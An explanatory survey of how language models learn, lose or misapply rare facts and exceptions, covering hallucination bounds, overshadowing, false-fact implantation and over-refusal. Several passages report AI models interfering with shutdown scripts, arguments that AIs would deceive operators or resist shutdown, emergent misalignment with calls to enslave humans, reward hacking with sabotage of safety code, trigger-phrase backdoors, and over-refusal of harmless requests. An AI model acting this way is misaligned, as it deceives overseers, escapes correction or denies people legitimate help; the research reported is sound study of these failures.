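| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 77.7% | 9.1% |
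| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 14.0% | 73.2% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% | 22.5% |

The two tests use different questions, so the gap between their scores does not measure the benefit of search. For the memory test, the team kept only questions that five open models had all failed and whose answers are in Wikipedia. Many questions in the search test require several facts, and the team removed any that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Still, scores vary much less between models when they can search (60% to 84%) than when they answer from memory (16% to 76%).

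*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's report on a new model, provides a fairer comparison. A smaller model with search did substantially better than a larger one without it on the same short factual questions. The developers also used search to find pages that helped with the benchmark questions, confirmed that training on those pages raised the scores, and checked whether the pages were already in the training text. This let them determine whether the training text lacked a page or the model had not learned enough from it.

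Search does not remove errors entirely. Even Gemini 3 Pro got about 12% of the answers it attempted with search wrong.

### Facts seen once and the error rate

Kalai and colleagues derived a minimum error rate for base models from the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If the text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them concern someone whose birthday is stated nowhere else, the singleton rate is 20%.

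If a researcher removes one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the collection contains nothing about that person's birthday. This rate is therefore an estimate of how often a new statement from the same source will concern someone whose birthday is not in the collection. The same arithmetic applies to the singletons among Feldman's bird photographs.

If people ask about each birthday as often as the training text mentions it, about 20% of the questions will concern people missing from that text. A base model that always gives a date will guess these birthdays right once in 365 times, so its overall error rate will be just under 20%. The 2,000 singletons are used only to estimate the share of questions about missing people, and any singletons that the model fails to store will add further errors.

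The 10,000 must be statements, not people. If there were 10,000 people, with 2,000 appearing once and the other 8,000 appearing five times each, there would be 42,000 statements and the singleton rate would be under 5%.

Kalai and colleagues' theorem makes allowance for chance and for the model's calibration. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

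where W is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, 364 for birthdays, and N is the number of training examples. With N = 10,000, the third term is about 0.90, so the theorem guarantees nothing and the 20% is only an expectation. With 100 million examples and the same singleton rate, the two correction terms come to about 0.02, and the guaranteed minimum is about 18% minus δ.

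The proof uses the model to classify statements as true or false. Half of the statements are true and half are random false ones, and the model accepts a statement if it gives the answer a probability above 1/364. For an unfamiliar person, the model gives each date a probability of about 1/365, so it rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half of the statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from the corrections, a model's error rate in producing answers is at least twice its error rate in classifying statements. If 20% of the people are unfamiliar, the error rate in producing answers is therefore at least 2 × ½ × 20% = 20%.

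The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's answers pass the 1/364 threshold and how often answers in the real text do. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, if the two frequencies differed, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would reduce the loss.

The theorem assumes that the facts are random and unrelated, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the last two assumptions fail. When facts are related, a model may infer some that it hasn't seen, so the theorem does not apply to questions with a useful pattern.

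An earlier version, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, did not cover questions or the answer "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of the 2023 bound gives no useful limit when the training collection is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship in trained models and found that its size varied considerably with the model and the data. The singleton rate therefore predicts which kinds of fact will cause errors better than it predicts the exact number of errors.

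### Guessing or abstaining

A model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no errors, so hallucination is not inevitable. In the birthday example, a model could give the dates it has stored and abstain for everyone else. This is consistent with the theorem because the model would be miscalibrated. It would abstain where the training text gives a date, which would make δ about 20% and reduce the guaranteed minimum to zero.

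Developers can encourage abstaining in post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests reward guessing instead. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with even a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests test instructions that state a confidence level t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. Answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.9, for example, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so an answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.

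In Cheng and colleagues' memory test, the ranking of models depends on how wrong answers are scored. OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7%. But o3 declined only 1.9% of the questions and got about 41% wrong, whereas GPT-5 got about 31% wrong. If one point were deducted for each wrong answer, GPT-5 would score about 25 points per 100 questions and o3 about 16. GPT-5 mini got only about 16% wrong, but it declined two-thirds of the questions, which would make it frustrating to use without a search tool.

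### When a common association displaces a rarer one

A model can also give the wrong answer even when it was trained on the right fact, because a more common association displaces it. Yuji Zhang's team called this knowledge overshadowing in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024). For example, when they asked a model for a "famous singer in North Korea", it answered Kim Jong Un, a politician, because the words "North Korea" outweighed "singer".

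In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), the team trained models from scratch on artificial data, so that they could control exactly what each model saw. The data contained pairs of statements that shared most of their words. "Happy New" leads to "Year", for instance, and "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day", although most of the training statements were random strings of tokens. One type of statement was more common than the other. The team measured how far the common answer intruded on the rare prompt:

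R = P(common answer | rare prompt) / P(common answer | common prompt)

They varied three quantities, one at a time. P is how many times more common the common type is, from 2 to 100. L is the length of the prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes the rare one, and S is the size of the model. In each case, R rose in a straight line with the logarithm:

R = α log(P / P₀), R = β log(L / L₀), R = γ log(S / S₀)

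where the Greek letters and the quantities marked ₀ are constants that the team fitted to the results. Going from 2:1 to 20:1 therefore adds as much intrusion as going from 5:1 to 50:1. The lines must flatten eventually, because probabilities have an upper limit. Within the range they tested, the formulas predicted error rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences with an average relative error of 8%.

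The effect of P means that a model can get a fact wrong when a similar fact is much more common, even if the fact itself is not rare in absolute terms. The effect of L matches the two-weight model, in which exceptions with more distinctive features were easier to keep. The team saw a similar effect in GPT-4o. When they briefly described putting a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o correctly put the chance of finding the cat alive at 0%. When they gave a longer description that still included the word "dead", it answered 50%, the familiar answer for a cat that starts out alive.

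The effect of size is more surprising, because Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models do better on rare facts. The two studies measured different things, and both findings could hold if a larger model stores more facts but doesn't improve as much at choosing between similar ones. The pattern of storage and recall in the Gemma models is consistent with this. The models in the overshadowing experiments were also small by 2026 standards, with at most 13 billion weights, and their training data was mostly artificial.

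The team's correction, called CoDA, requires no further training. It hides words in the prompt one at a time to find one that the model is neglecting, then compares the probability of each possible answer with and without that word:

score of an answer = log P(answer | full prompt) − log P(answer | prompt with the word hidden)

Suppose the full prompt about a North Korean singer gives "Kim Jong Un" a probability of 0.30 and a real singer 0.10. With "singer" hidden, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.01. The scores, using natural logarithms, are about −0.7 and +2.3, so the model now names the singer. To exclude nonsensical answers, the method considers only those with at least 1% of the probability of the most likely answer.

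On the team's own test, the correction raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5% and that of a 7B Llama 2 model from 20.8% to 46.8%. On a test that asked for an unusual ending to a familiar proverb, Llama's accuracy rose from 28.8% to 41.9%. The method cannot supply a fact the model never stored, and it works less well when the common association is much stronger than the rare one.

### Generic statements and unusual tasks

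Text about birds contains a similar imbalance, because "birds fly" is a familiar sentence and penguins are a special case. Linguists call "birds fly" a generic, a sentence that states a regularity without indicating how many cases follow it. *Know your exceptions* (2024) notes that penguins and ostriches do not make the sentence false.

Allaway and colleagues' *Penguins Don't Fly* (2022) examines generics, such as "birds fly", using both instantiations (cases that fit) and exceptions. Testing only one of these would be misleading. A model that accepts "penguins fly" has applied the generic to an exception, while a model that rejects "birds fly" because of penguins has treated the generic as a claim about every bird.

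Tasks can be rare too. People often make acronyms from the first letters of words but seldom from the second letters, although using the second letters is no more complicated. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicts that language models will do worse on the rare task because they learned from the statistics of Internet text. It also predicts that they will do worse when the correct answer is an improbable string of words or letters, even if the task has only one right answer. It predicts a smaller effect for improbable inputs.

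OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did much better than its predecessors on rare versions of common tasks, as McCoy, Yao and colleagues found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). But it still answered more accurately, and needed less reasoning text, on probable tasks and examples than on improbable ones.

Reasoning probably helps here because the model can carry out a procedure step by step. Kalai and colleagues give the example of counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted one D. A model can't work out an unknown birthday this way.

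OpenAI's o1 dates from 2024, so it isn't clear whether the newest reasoning models share its weakness. The evidence on rare facts is more recent. Gemini 3 Pro recalled fewer rare facts than popular ones even when it reasoned, and more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors in Calderon and colleagues' test were failures to recall facts it had stored.

### Training on generated text

Rare facts may become rarer if developers train new models on text that older models have written. According to *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that repeating this process causes model collapse, in which the tails of the original data disappear.

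Suppose a fact appears in one of 10,000 training documents, and a model includes each fact in a new document with a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. If the model writes 10,000 documents, one of them will contain the fact on average, but there is about a 37% chance that none will. A second model trained only on those documents can't recover a missing fact. After ten such rounds, the fact has about an 84% chance of having disappeared. A fact that started in ten documents would have an 18% chance of disappearing, and one that started in 1,000 would almost certainly survive. Rare facts are therefore more likely to be lost even when the model has no bias against them. If the model also favours common answers, as in overshadowing, the loss should be faster.

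This calculation assumes that each round replaces the previous data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that developers more often add generated text to the real text they already have. In its experiments, replacing the data led towards collapse, but accumulating it did not. The paper also proves that, in a simplified model, accumulating data keeps the error on new data below a fixed limit, however many rounds there are.

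Researchers still disagree about how well keeping real data prevents model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes one study in which collapse persisted even with a mixture of real and generated data, and another arguing that adding generated data to the existing data, rather than replacing it, only delays collapse. Keeping the real text preserves the document with the rare fact. But if nine generated collections of the same size are added and all omit the fact, its share of the data falls from one document in 10,000 to one in 100,000. A limit on average error doesn't rule out that loss, so a developer would have to test rare facts separately.

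## Exceptions trained into a model on purpose

A language model picks up most of its exceptions by accident, from text that mentions them, but developers also add some deliberately. They may want a model that answers questions about chemistry but not about making nerve gas, or one that works hard on a task but stops when a person tells it to. A deliberate exception can fail in the same ways as the fact that penguins can't fly. The general rule may override it, or training on it may change the model's answers to other questions.

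### A false sum

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses arithmetic to argue that the general rule will usually override the exception. He imagines a system that has learned addition from many problems. Developers then train it to answer 555 to "222 + 222" as a special case. He argues that training might produce that answer on familiar problems, but the exception would very likely fail on unfamiliar ones.

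In the discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he had once asked people why it would be hard to build an artificial general intelligence that believed 222 + 222 = 555. He gave up because too many of them disliked the framing. Several readers then tried to answer.

One reader argued that a capable AI would have general machinery for correcting its mistakes. If it had been trained to believe that 222 + 222 = 555, but combined two piles of 222 apples and counted 444, the surprise should lead it to revise whatever produced the wrong prediction. Developers would have to protect the false sum from that process, and then protect the safeguard as well. The AI would also look for general principles, and would notice that 111 + 111 = 222 and that four 111s make 444. It might resolve the conflict by treating "222 + 222" as a memory test, telling its operators 555 while using 444 in its plans.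 Another reader suggested that the AI could avoid the forbidden sum by multiplying both numbers by four, adding them to get 1,776, and dividing by four.

The false sum causes so much trouble because the rest of arithmetic gives 444. If both answers hold, then

444 = 555, so 0 = 111, so 0 = 1

and every number equals every other. Developers could avoid this contradiction by defining a new operation, ⊕, that matches addition except that 222 ⊕ 222 = 555. But then

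(222 ⊕ 222) ⊕ 1 = 556, while 222 ⊕ (222 ⊕ 1) = 445

so the total depends on the order of counting. A learner that needs to count things therefore has a practical reason to go on using ordinary addition.

### Accepting shutdown

Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Whatever its goal, an AI will almost always achieve less of it if it is shut down. For an AI that is good at finding and removing obstacles, accepting shutdown is therefore an exception to how it otherwise behaves. He expects the general skill of removing obstacles to carry over to new situations better than the exception.

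Nate Soares, also of MIRI, applied similar reasoning to honesty in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). He imagines developers who train an AI to abandon any line of thought that involves deceiving them. The AI still has a goal that deception would serve and general skills for getting around obstacles. It may restate its problem in abstract terms, solve that version and translate the solution back, without having any thought it was trained to recognise as deceptive. Soares argues that the usefulness of deception is a fact about the AI's situation, so a good enough problem-solver can discover it in many ways.

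Both arguments assume the AI has a goal that shutdown or honesty would obstruct. Some researchers reply that deference could be part of the goal. An AI that aimed to give people what they wanted, but was uncertain what that was, could treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it had made a mistake. Accepting shutdown would then follow from its rule. The disagreement is partly about whether training can produce such a goal, and whether the AI would still defer once it was confident it knew better.

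Shutdown experiments on current models reveal little about whether an exception added in training would survive in a much more capable system, because they mostly test how models interpret a prompt. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems, found that some models interfered with a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reported that the interference stopped when his team told the models that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing. Palisade's staff reply that some models interfered even after explicit instructions, and that moving the instructions from the user's message to the developer's made this more common.

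### Why "went" is easier to keep

A false sum conflicts with facts that a learner uses all the time, and no other facts help to explain it. The many irregular facts that networks already hold are different, so they don't undermine the false-sum argument. Networks learn "went" without any mechanism turning it back into "goed", but an irregular verb contradicts nothing else that a speaker needs to know. A penguin does contradict the rule that birds fly, but other facts, such as its small wings and heavy body, help to explain why it can't fly.

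Even so, contradiction alone doesn't remove an exception. The addition network that Doshi and colleagues trained without weight decay kept about 1,650 random answers and still got new sums right. Only strong weight decay made the network replace the random answers with true sums. The network only answered isolated sums, so it never had to use one answer to work out another. The argument about 555 applies only to a learner that meets the consequences of its errors and has some process that acts on them. Experiments with implanted falsehoods can partly test whether present language models have such a process.

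### Implanting a false fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on invented news articles, textbook passages and similar documents written as if a false claim were true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used it to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The training data for each fact was 40,000 invented documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

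The researchers measured how deeply a model "believed" a fact by its behaviour and internal activity. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use 450°F when it writes code for a smart oven, and should account for the higher temperature when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. It should also keep to the claim when challenged. To test this, the researchers asked models to find errors in a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

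| Kind of false fact | Example | Result when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Usually kept |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf | Usually kept |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually kept |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often abandoned |

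The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The reader predicted almost the reverse for 555, expecting an AI to recite the false sum but calculate with the true one. In both cases, the model keeps two incompatible answers, and the prompt determines which one it gives.

Slocum and colleagues also looked for a difference between true and implanted false facts in a model's internal activity. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained a simple classifier on its activity to separate true statements from false ones, always testing it on a fact it had not seen. The classifier did not detect any of the false events dated after the training data, and it missed three of the five earlier ones. It did detect the less plausible facts, but it may have picked up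 quirks of the invented documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The result therefore doesn't prove that the model represented those facts as false.

The probability that the original model gave to the false answer was the best predictor of success, explaining about 60% of the variation between facts on most of the tests. The original model's ratings of each fact's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted success less well. Implausible facts also needed more varied documents. When the team cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 while keeping the amount of training the same, results for the more plausible facts did not get worse, but the share of answers that agreed with one blatant falsehood fell from 80% to 50%.

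These results support the idea that a falsehood is harder to keep when more of a model's knowledge contradicts it, but they give less support to the idea that a capable learner will find and correct the falsehood by itself. In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues told Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, to think critically and look for contradictions. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, hardly reduced its agreement with the implanted facts. In one case it recalled that 350°F was the common advice for cakes and still chose 450°F. They suggest that current training gives models little incentive to question firmly held beliefs. A system that acted in the world and repeatedly saw the bad results of a false belief would have more reason to question it.

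The comparison with 222 + 222 is also imperfect because the team implanted each claim through documents describing a world in which it made sense, not as an isolated exception. For gravity, such a description can include whether the Earth's year has a different length and, if not, why not. When the researchers edited a model's weights directly, one short claim at a time, the claims rarely affected related answers. So the best-supported falsehoods behaved more like new rules than like exceptions to an old one.

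*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also notes that implanting facts sometimes fails, especially when the claims are implausible, and advises researchers to check each fact they plan to rely on.

### Changing what a model says

Developers may instead want to stop a model from doing something it learned in pretraining. A few rounds of fine-tuning may remove the behaviour from its answers but leave the underlying ability intact. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long it takes to remove each.

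They first trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which every symbol had several interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. In the main experiment, they then deleted half of the expansions and fine-tuned the network on sequences that used only the rest. The network soon stopped producing the deleted expansions but could still interpret them. When the researchers put a deleted expansion in the input, the network's internal activity was nearly the same as for a permitted synonym, and the network still predicted the next symbol correctly. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

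The two changes have different causes. The training data keeps pushing the network in one direction, away from producing the deleted expansions. It has no consistent effect on the network's ability to interpret them, which random variation between batches gradually erodes. With the optimiser that the team used, every step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, η. After t steps,

movement under a steady push ≈ η × t

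movement under random pushes ≈ η × √t

The number of steps a weight needs to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η under a steady push and to 1/η² under random pushes, where η is the learning rate. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should make suppression take ten times as long and the loss of the ability a hundred times as long. The results at three learning rates fitted this pattern.

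Weight decay could make the model lose the ability sooner. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented the loss, without affecting the initial suppression. Developers who use such a penalty to protect a model's general abilities may therefore also preserve the ability they meant to remove.

Luo and colleagues saw the same order in a small model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. Within 100 steps, the model no longer wrote French well, but its internal response to French sentences deteriorated only later. A little training on French restored the language at once if it came before that deterioration, but afterwards the model relearned French much less easily.

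This partly supports the suspicion that training on an exception may change only a model's output. But nothing in these networks restored the suppressed behaviour, and with enough training the underlying ability faded too. The fine-tuning also only narrowed the network's choices. When the researchers trained the network on new rules, it forgot and then relearned, a pattern they left for later work. In two open code-writing models, they found the separation between the two changes only in some cases.

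### When a narrow exception spreads

A falsehood can also affect answers that have nothing to do with it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, checked whether models with an implanted fact could still tell real things from fictional ones. They used an 8-billion-weight Qwen model and calculated

separation = average P("real") for 24 real things − average P("real") for 24 fictional things

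A score of 1 means that a model perfectly separates real things from made-up ones such as "the Ondari River". The original model could tell them apart, but models with a single false fact implanted by synthetic documents lost part of this ability. Their results on standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics hardly changed, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the damage. The damage may occur because the synthetic documents mention unfamiliar things in the style of real news, which teaches the model to accept unfamiliar names in general.

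The best-known case of spread involves behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and did not mention the security flaws. The examples had no other harmful content. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some recommended dangerous actions, and others said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

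The controls helped identify the cause. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the change. Models trained on the same insecure code also stayed well behaved when the user in the training examples had asked for it for a computer security class. The insecure code therefore mattered less than what it implied about the assistant. A third group, trained to comply with harmful requests, accepted such requests more readily than the insecure-code models but gave fewer misaligned answers to the open questions. The team also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared. Without the phrase, the model behaved almost normally.

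Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, found the effect with other narrow data, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. Some of the same researchers later trained a model to give bad medical advice with little misalignment elsewhere, but they had to penalise it for behaving differently on other subjects. Without the penalty, training favoured the broader change in behaviour, which fitted the data with a smaller change to the weights.

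A network can fit the insecure code by learning "write insecure code for these requests" or by shifting towards the general pattern of a careless or malicious assistant. It already learned that pattern in pretraining, from the many texts in which such characters appear. The second solution resembles the background shortcut in Waterbirds, since it fits the training examples easily but gives wrong answers elsewhere. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, supports this explanation. After narrow fine-tuning on bad answers, a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters became stronger, and artificially strengthening or weakening it changed the rate of misaligned answers. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples reversed most of the effect.

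### Giving the model a reason

If the implied character of the assistant causes the spread, developers can try to change what the examples imply. In inoculation prompting, they add to the training examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues illustrate the method with training answers that are all in Spanish and all in capital letters. They trained a model on these answers with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". When they removed the instruction, the model still wrote in capitals but answered in English.

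The loss function suggests why this works. As with the memorised puffin, an example pushes less on the weights once the model gives its answer a high probability. The strength of the push is roughly 1 − P, where P is that probability. Suppose a model gives a piece of insecure code a probability of 0.05 after an ordinary request and 0.80 after an instruction to write insecure code. The push is then about 0.95 after the ordinary request and 0.20 after the instruction. This smaller push makes training less likely to change how the model behaves without the instruction. Any change that remains can also depend on the instruction, much as the penguin weight in the two-weight model depends on the input being a penguin.

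MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic measured the effect in a more realistic setting in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They trained a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. The model learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It also misbehaved in other ways, including sabotaging code for safety research. Ordinary safety training with chat-style requests made it behave well in conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained on longer tasks with tools. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated in over 99% of cases, but its other misbehaviour was 75–90% lower.

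The method reduces spillover but does not prevent the behaviour itself. It also requires developers to know which unwanted behaviour the data will teach. A model that has learned to associate a behaviour with an instruction may produce it again when a user gives a similar instruction.

In a related experiment, Sutradhar and Roger trained one model on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, always stating the relevant fact beforehand in a marked part of the prompt. The model kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones. When they put a new false fact in the marked place, the model presented it as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. But when challenged, it gave up false facts more often than models trained on a single fact, especially when the facts were blatantly false. The marker seems to have limited the falsehoods'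 effect on the model's other knowledge but made them easier to dislodge.

### Rules and judgement

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes the character and conduct it wants from the model. In it, Anthropic generally favours good judgement over strict rules, partly because training on narrow behaviour can have broad effects on the model's understanding of itself.

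The constitution's example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic, even in unusual cases where this is not in the person's interest. The constitution warns that if Claude learned to follow this rule, it might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. The reasoning is the same as in the insecure-code experiment, though here the rule is well meant. Training on the cases where the rule gives the wrong answer would do the damage, because those cases suggest that the assistant has some motive other than helping.

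The constitution still sets a few absolute limits, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. In it, Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down, and explains why. Explaining a rule may help as an inoculation prompt does, by giving the model an interpretation of the training cases that does less harm in other situations. But the constitution sets out Anthropic's reasoning and intentions, and is not itself evidence that judgement generalises better than rules. Relying on judgement is also risky in the cases that worry Yudkowsky, because an AI that weighs each request to shut down may refuse one.

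### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training also produces ordinary absorption, where a model applies a general rule to an exception. A model learns to refuse dangerous requests and then refuses harmless ones that resemble them, a mistake researchers call over-refusal. For example, programmers routinely ask how to "kill" a process, meaning to stop a program, and a model may refuse because the word "kill" often signals danger in other requests.

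Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* to measure how often models refuse safe questions. It has 250 safe questions that contain alarming words or themes, and 200 unsafe ones for comparison, so that a model can't score well just by answering everything. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions when used with its developer's original recommended system prompt. In *OR-Bench* (2024), Cui and colleagues tested many more models on a much larger set of harmless requests that looked harmful. The models that rejected the most dangerous requests also tended to reject the most harmless ones.

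Refusal rates for ordinary requests have since fallen a long way. Anthropic's system cards report that its Claude models of late 2025 refused well under 1% of harmless requests in the company's standard tests. That figure isn't comparable with Llama 2's 38%, because *XSTest* consists entirely of questions chosen to provoke mistakes.

A low average refusal rate can hide a high rate for people who ask unusual questions, such as nurses and toxicologists who need to discuss lethal doses. Averages can hide poor results for minority groups in image collections in the same way. To detect the problem, a developer has to test these unusual requests separately. The test also has to include dangerous requests with similar wording, since a model could reach zero refusals by dropping the safety rule.

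## Rare cases in safety-critical systems

In a hospital or on a road, a neural network's mistake on one unusual case can kill someone, so a few rare errors can do more harm than all the common errors combined. By comparison, when a chatbot wrongly refuses a nurse's question, the nurse usually loses a few minutes.

### Frequency, error rate and severity

For each kind of case that a system meets,

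expected harm = frequency × error rate × severity

and the total is the sum over all kinds. Suppose a program screens 100,000 chest X-rays. An error on an ordinary scan leads to an unnecessary appointment, which counts as 1 unit of harm. One scan in 1,000 shows a rare and dangerous condition, and missing it counts as 100 units.

| | Ordinary scans | Rare condition |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 99,900 | 100 |
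| Error rate | 1% | 40% |
| Errors | 999 | 40 |
| Harm per error | 1 | 100 |
| Total harm | 999 | 4,000 |

The rare condition makes up 0.1% of the scans and causes 80% of the harm. Overall accuracy is 98.96%. If the developers halved the errors on ordinary scans, accuracy would rise to 99.46%, but total harm would fall by only 10%. If they cut the error rate on the rare condition to 1%, accuracy would rise only to 99.00%, but total harm would fall by 78%.

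The rare condition causes most of the harm in this example because its error rate is 40 times as high as on ordinary scans and each error is 100 times as bad, which together outweigh ordinary scans being 999 times as common. Rare cases don't always cause most of the harm. If a missed case counted as 10 units instead of 100, the rare condition would cause 29% of it. The severity figures are judgements, and doctors and patients may disagree about them.

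### How many trials a test needs

If a condition appears in one of every 1,000 scans, a random test set of 1,000 scans has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. A set of 10,000 will contain about ten. Even if the program gets all ten right, the developers can only rule out error rates above about 26% for that condition, at 95% confidence.

The same reasoning gives a general limit. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, then

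P(no failures in n trials) = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a system fails with a small probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in ten million at this confidence level takes about 30 million trials if none fail, and about 47 million if one does.

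If a system fails on average once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 uses has only a 1% chance of revealing the problem. Users may quickly reach a million uses, which have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, or three million, which have a 95% chance.

The bound also assumes that the trials resemble later use and that the system stays the same. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. NHTSA noted that Waymo's driving system had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about two million a week. But Waymo had since changed the software in a way that affected how its cars behaved near school buses, so the earlier miles no longer directly tested the software on the road.

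### Forecasting failures that a test does not contain

Developers test language models on hundreds or thousands of prompts and then use them to answer billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures at a larger scale from small tests in which no failures had occurred.

Their method uses the fact that a language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt may lead to 999 refusals and one harmful answer. The team calls the probability that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability, p. A test that samples one answer per prompt will usually miss the behaviour when p = 0.001. Researchers can instead estimate p by sampling many answers, or calculate the probability of one particular answer directly from the model.

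They then convert each probability to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores should follow a simple pattern. If the team plots the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score, the top end should be close to a straight line. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to prompts too rare for the test to contain. This is equivalent to assuming that

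−ln(highest p among n prompts) ≈ C / nᵏ

where C and k come from the fitted line. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Between the two, −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter. If it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase, the worst prompt among 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.6%, and the worst among 100,000 about 2%.

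In the main experiments, the team used a model to write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, asking how to make it. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against samples of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was larger than a factor of ten, at 1.7 powers of ten, so some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they falsely reassure developers.

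Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other harmful wording. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability of producing the keyword would exceed one half.

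The method assumes that people will send the same mixture of prompts after release as in the test. An attacker who studies the model and adjusts the prompts breaks this assumption, as does a new use that the test didn't include. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so a different random test set can give a different line. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three powers of ten. They expect the line to hold further, but forecasting from thousands of prompts to billions would extend it much further than they tested.

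Another way to save trials is to make the rare behaviour common and then correct for having done so. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this technique, importance sampling, to harmful answers. Researchers sample from a copy of the model that they have steered towards the harmful behaviour, and weight each answer by

weight = P(answer from the original model) / P(answer from the steered copy)

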